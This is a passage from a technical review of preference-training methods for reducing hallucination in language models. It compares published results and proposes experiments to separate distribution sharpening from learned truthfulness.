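|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8 | 73.4 | 81.0 |
| After Mask-DPO | 70.7 | 89.8 | 94.1 |

If training had only made good answers more frequent (pure sharpening), the untrained model should catch up as the number of samples grows. Gu and colleagues argue that it does not, and conclude that training changed the model's internal knowledge. But the gap shrank from 23 points to 13, and 256 samples cover only a tiny part of the possible long answers. The experiment makes pure sharpening unlikely but doesn't establish that the model learned new facts.

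They did not report entropy or calibration, but two other results hint at whether training sharpened the model's output distribution. Sampled answers scored 1.4 points below greedy ones before training and 6.9 points below afterwards. Strong sharpening should have narrowed that gap. On the other hand, the answers became more predictable when scored with GPT-2, a much older model, as their average perplexity fell from 44.2 to 34.9.

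### Correcting preference labels

F-DPO, a method by Chaduvula and colleagues, starts from an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini marks each answer as factual or hallucinated, and the method swaps the chosen and rejected answers when only the rejected one is factual. The researchers also added false answers by having a language model insert plausible errors into correct ones. The final dataset has about 45,000 pairs.

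The method also changes the DPO loss by subtracting a margin of 100 from the log-probability gap when only the chosen answer is factual. At β = 0.1, once the gap has widened by 50 nats, ordinary DPO almost stops training on the pair, while F-DPO's gradient weight is still 99 per cent of its maximum.

The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.424 to 0.084, compared with 0.302 after ordinary DPO. The next table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately for this model.

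| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.302 |
| Ordinary DPO, corrected labels | 0.280 |
| Extra margin, original labels | 0.150 |
| Extra margin, corrected labels | 0.084 |

The extra margin had a larger effect than correcting the labels, although the margin also uses the fact check to select pairs. Correcting the labels tests their contribution more cleanly because it leaves the answers and the loss unchanged. With ordinary DPO, correcting the labels reduced hallucinations in all five models for which Chaduvula and colleagues report this comparison. With the full method, however, Gemma-2-2B's hallucination rate rose from 0.098 to 0.116.

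GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have learned some of its quirks. TruthfulQA does not depend on this judge. It tested whether Qwen2.5-14B gave the highest probability to the one true option in a list. F-DPO raised the model's accuracy from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2. At least 42 of the 500 questions must have changed from wrong to right. Simple rescaling of the options' probabilities would leave their order unchanged, so F-DPO must have corrected the ranking on some questions. The paper does not compare entropy or calibration.

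### Matching the length of the answers

Fact-checked pairs can still contain misleading cues, such as length. An answer with fewer false claims is often shorter, so a model may learn to write less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10 per cent. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, checked the claims with web searches, and chose the pair with the largest difference in the share of correct claims.

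Training Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning raised the average share of correct claims on six benchmarks from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent. DPO on 3,700 length-matched pairs then raised it to 67.8 per cent. The number of correct claims per answer also rose slightly, from 23.5 in the original model to 25.7, so the model did not improve merely by writing less.

But GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 37.8 per cent of comparisons. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used online reinforcement learning and found that a model can become factual without being useful. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent, with 68.1 per cent of claims correct. These experiments again measured accuracy and usefulness,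 but not entropy or calibration.

### Better choice of claims or better answers

A model can improve on an open request such as "write a biography" by avoiding subjects it knows poorly, but it can't do this when asked for a person's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvement on open requests carries over to such specific questions. After they applied Tian and colleagues' method to Qwen2-7B, its accuracy on FactualBench stayed at 56.2 per cent. FLAME's full method, which combines training on facts with training on general instructions, lowered it to 55.2 per cent.

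Their own method trains on short questions and pairs the model's correct high-temperature answers with its wrong ones. Qwen2-7B improved to 58.8 per cent, and Baichuan1 improved from 48.2 to 57.4 per cent with 24,000 training questions. The test counts "I don't know" as wrong, so the models could not have gained by declining to answer. Both answers in a pair were sampled at the same temperature, so the direction of training had to come from the correctness label.

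### Predictions for temperature-labelled training

These experiments show that preference training can improve factual accuracy when the labels contain information about facts. They do not show how much of that improvement temperature labels could provide. The following tests would help to find out. "Closest result" means the most similar published experiment, usually with another kind of label.

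| Test | Prediction if only entropy falls | Prediction if the model learns truth | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model at the same entropy | Equal accuracy | Trained model is more accurate | ACPO, with six temperatures but no matched entropy |
| Greedy answers before and after | No general gain | More answers are true | Gain with Mask-DPO |
| Questions split by whether the modal answer is true | True answers become rarer where the modal answer is false | True answers become more common on some of these questions | F-DPO on TruthfulQA, without the split |
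| Equal-temperature pairs labelled by correctness | Temperature labels give much less of a gain than these pairs | Temperature labels give a similar gain | Gains from correctness labels, but no comparison with temperature labels |
| New pairs with a true hot answer and a false cold one | Training favours the cold answer | Training favours the hot answer | None |
| Semantic and lexical entropy | Changes follow the starting probabilities | Semantic entropy falls mainly where the favoured claim is true | None |
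| Errors when the model may decline | No fewer errors at the same rate of declining | Fewer errors at the same rate | Rewards for "I don't know", but no temperature labels |
| New domain | No gain over the untrained model at matched entropy | A gain over it | Gains from checked facts, without matched entropy |

No published experiment seems to have included the full set of tests for any kind of preference data. In the summarization experiment, greedy outputs improved when pairs were labelled by decoding method, but the experiment measured faithfulness rather than truthfulness and used beam search rather than low-temperature sampling for the chosen answers.

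### Matching entropy and examining greedy answers

The first comparison prevents a developer from mistaking sharper sampling for learning. Suppose that in the three-answer test, where A is true on 70 per cent of questions and B on the rest, a trained model has an entropy of 0.64 nats at T = 1. The untrained model has the same entropy at T = 1/3, where 60 per cent of its answers are true. If the trained model also scores 60 per cent, training has only had the effect of changing the temperature. A temperature change alone would not explain a score of 65 per cent.

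For longer texts, a researcher could estimate entropy by sampling many answers and averaging the negative logarithm of their probabilities. Lowering the temperature can raise the entropy of whole texts, so more than one temperature may give the same entropy. Plotting accuracy against entropy for both models would therefore be safest.

Greedy answers are easier to compare, but a change in them rules out only pure rescaling. Sharpening towards likely whole texts can also change greedy answers, and in mathematics it corrected a few. A general improvement on factual questions would be stronger evidence that the training taught truthfulness, especially if it included questions where the model's most common claim before training was false.

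### Finding questions on which the model is wrong

A researcher could identify those questions by drawing many answers from the untrained model, grouping them by meaning and checking whether the largest group is correct. They should use a second set of samples to measure the model's accuracy before training. If the same samples served both purposes, questions whose first samples happened to be unusually bad would seem to improve even if training had no effect.

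The researcher should then report accuracy separately for questions where the most common claim is true and questions where it is false, because sharpening could raise accuracy on the first kind enough to hide losses on the second.

The test needs many questions. Simhi and colleagues found both right and wrong answers on 3.4 per cent of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, mostly with samples at T = 0.5. At that rate, 10,000 TriviaQA questions would yield about 340 such questions, and the modal answer would be correct on some of those. Sampling at T = 1 or slightly above would find more, but the researcher should discard broken text so that the pairs contrast believable claims.

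### Separating the temperature label from the truth label

Temperature labels and correctness labels are easiest to compare on the same answers. A researcher could sample one answer at T = 0.5 and another at T = 1, keep the pairs in which exactly one is true, and train one copy of the model to prefer the T = 0.5 answer and another to prefer the true answer. In the three-answer test, the labels would agree on 60 per cent of these pairs and conflict on the other 40 per cent, where the T = 1 answer is true. Any systematic difference between the trained models would come from those conflicts. A third copy trained on random labels would show how much DPO changes the model without a consistent preference.

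In this comparison, the answers still differ in sampling temperature, so even the correctness labels would partly predict which answer was sampled at the lower temperature. Adding pairs sampled at equal temperature would remove that cue. Gu et al. and Zhang et al. have already shown that such pairs can improve accuracy.

The researcher should then test the model trained on temperature labels on new conflicting pairs, measuring how much training changed the log-probabilities of the true hot answer and the false cold answer in each pair. If training only sharpened the distribution, the cold answer would usually gain relative to the hot one. If the model had learned a general preference for truth, the hot answer would gain relative to the cold one at least some of the time, despite its lower starting probability. Answers of similar length would make this test easier to interpret.

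### Measuring variety, abstention and transfer

A fall in lexical entropy alone would not be evidence about the model's claims, and semantic entropy could fall because the model had settled on either true or false claims. A more useful test compares questions on which the model favoured a true claim before training with those on which it favoured a false one. Sharpening alone would usually narrow the range of claims on both kinds of question, whereas a model that had learned truthfulness should become less committed to some of its false claims.

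The researcher should also measure calibration. For short answers, the researcher could compare how often the model gives its most common claim with how often that claim is true.

The error rate can also mislead if the model can decline to answer. Suppose it answers 800 of 1,000 questions before training and gets 300 wrong. If it answers only 600 afterwards, declining 200 of those 800 at random would reduce the errors to about 225. A drop to 220 would therefore be little evidence that the model knew which questions to avoid, while a drop to 100 would be much stronger evidence. Long answers need a similar check that counts correct claims as well as wrong ones.

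Results from a new domain need the same care, because a lower effective temperature can carry over to any prompt. Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on fact-checked medical answers, and the share of correct claims in the biographies it wrote rose from 77.4 to 79.6 per cent. Training on biographies raised it to 82.1 per cent. Mask-DPO raised FactScore on biographies from 30.3 to 39.4 without training on them. However, the number of correct claims fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and the number of wrong claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, so some of what transferred was a tendency to make fewer claims. Short questions with known answers would show whether temperature-labelled training also helps a model answer correctly when it cannot change the subject.
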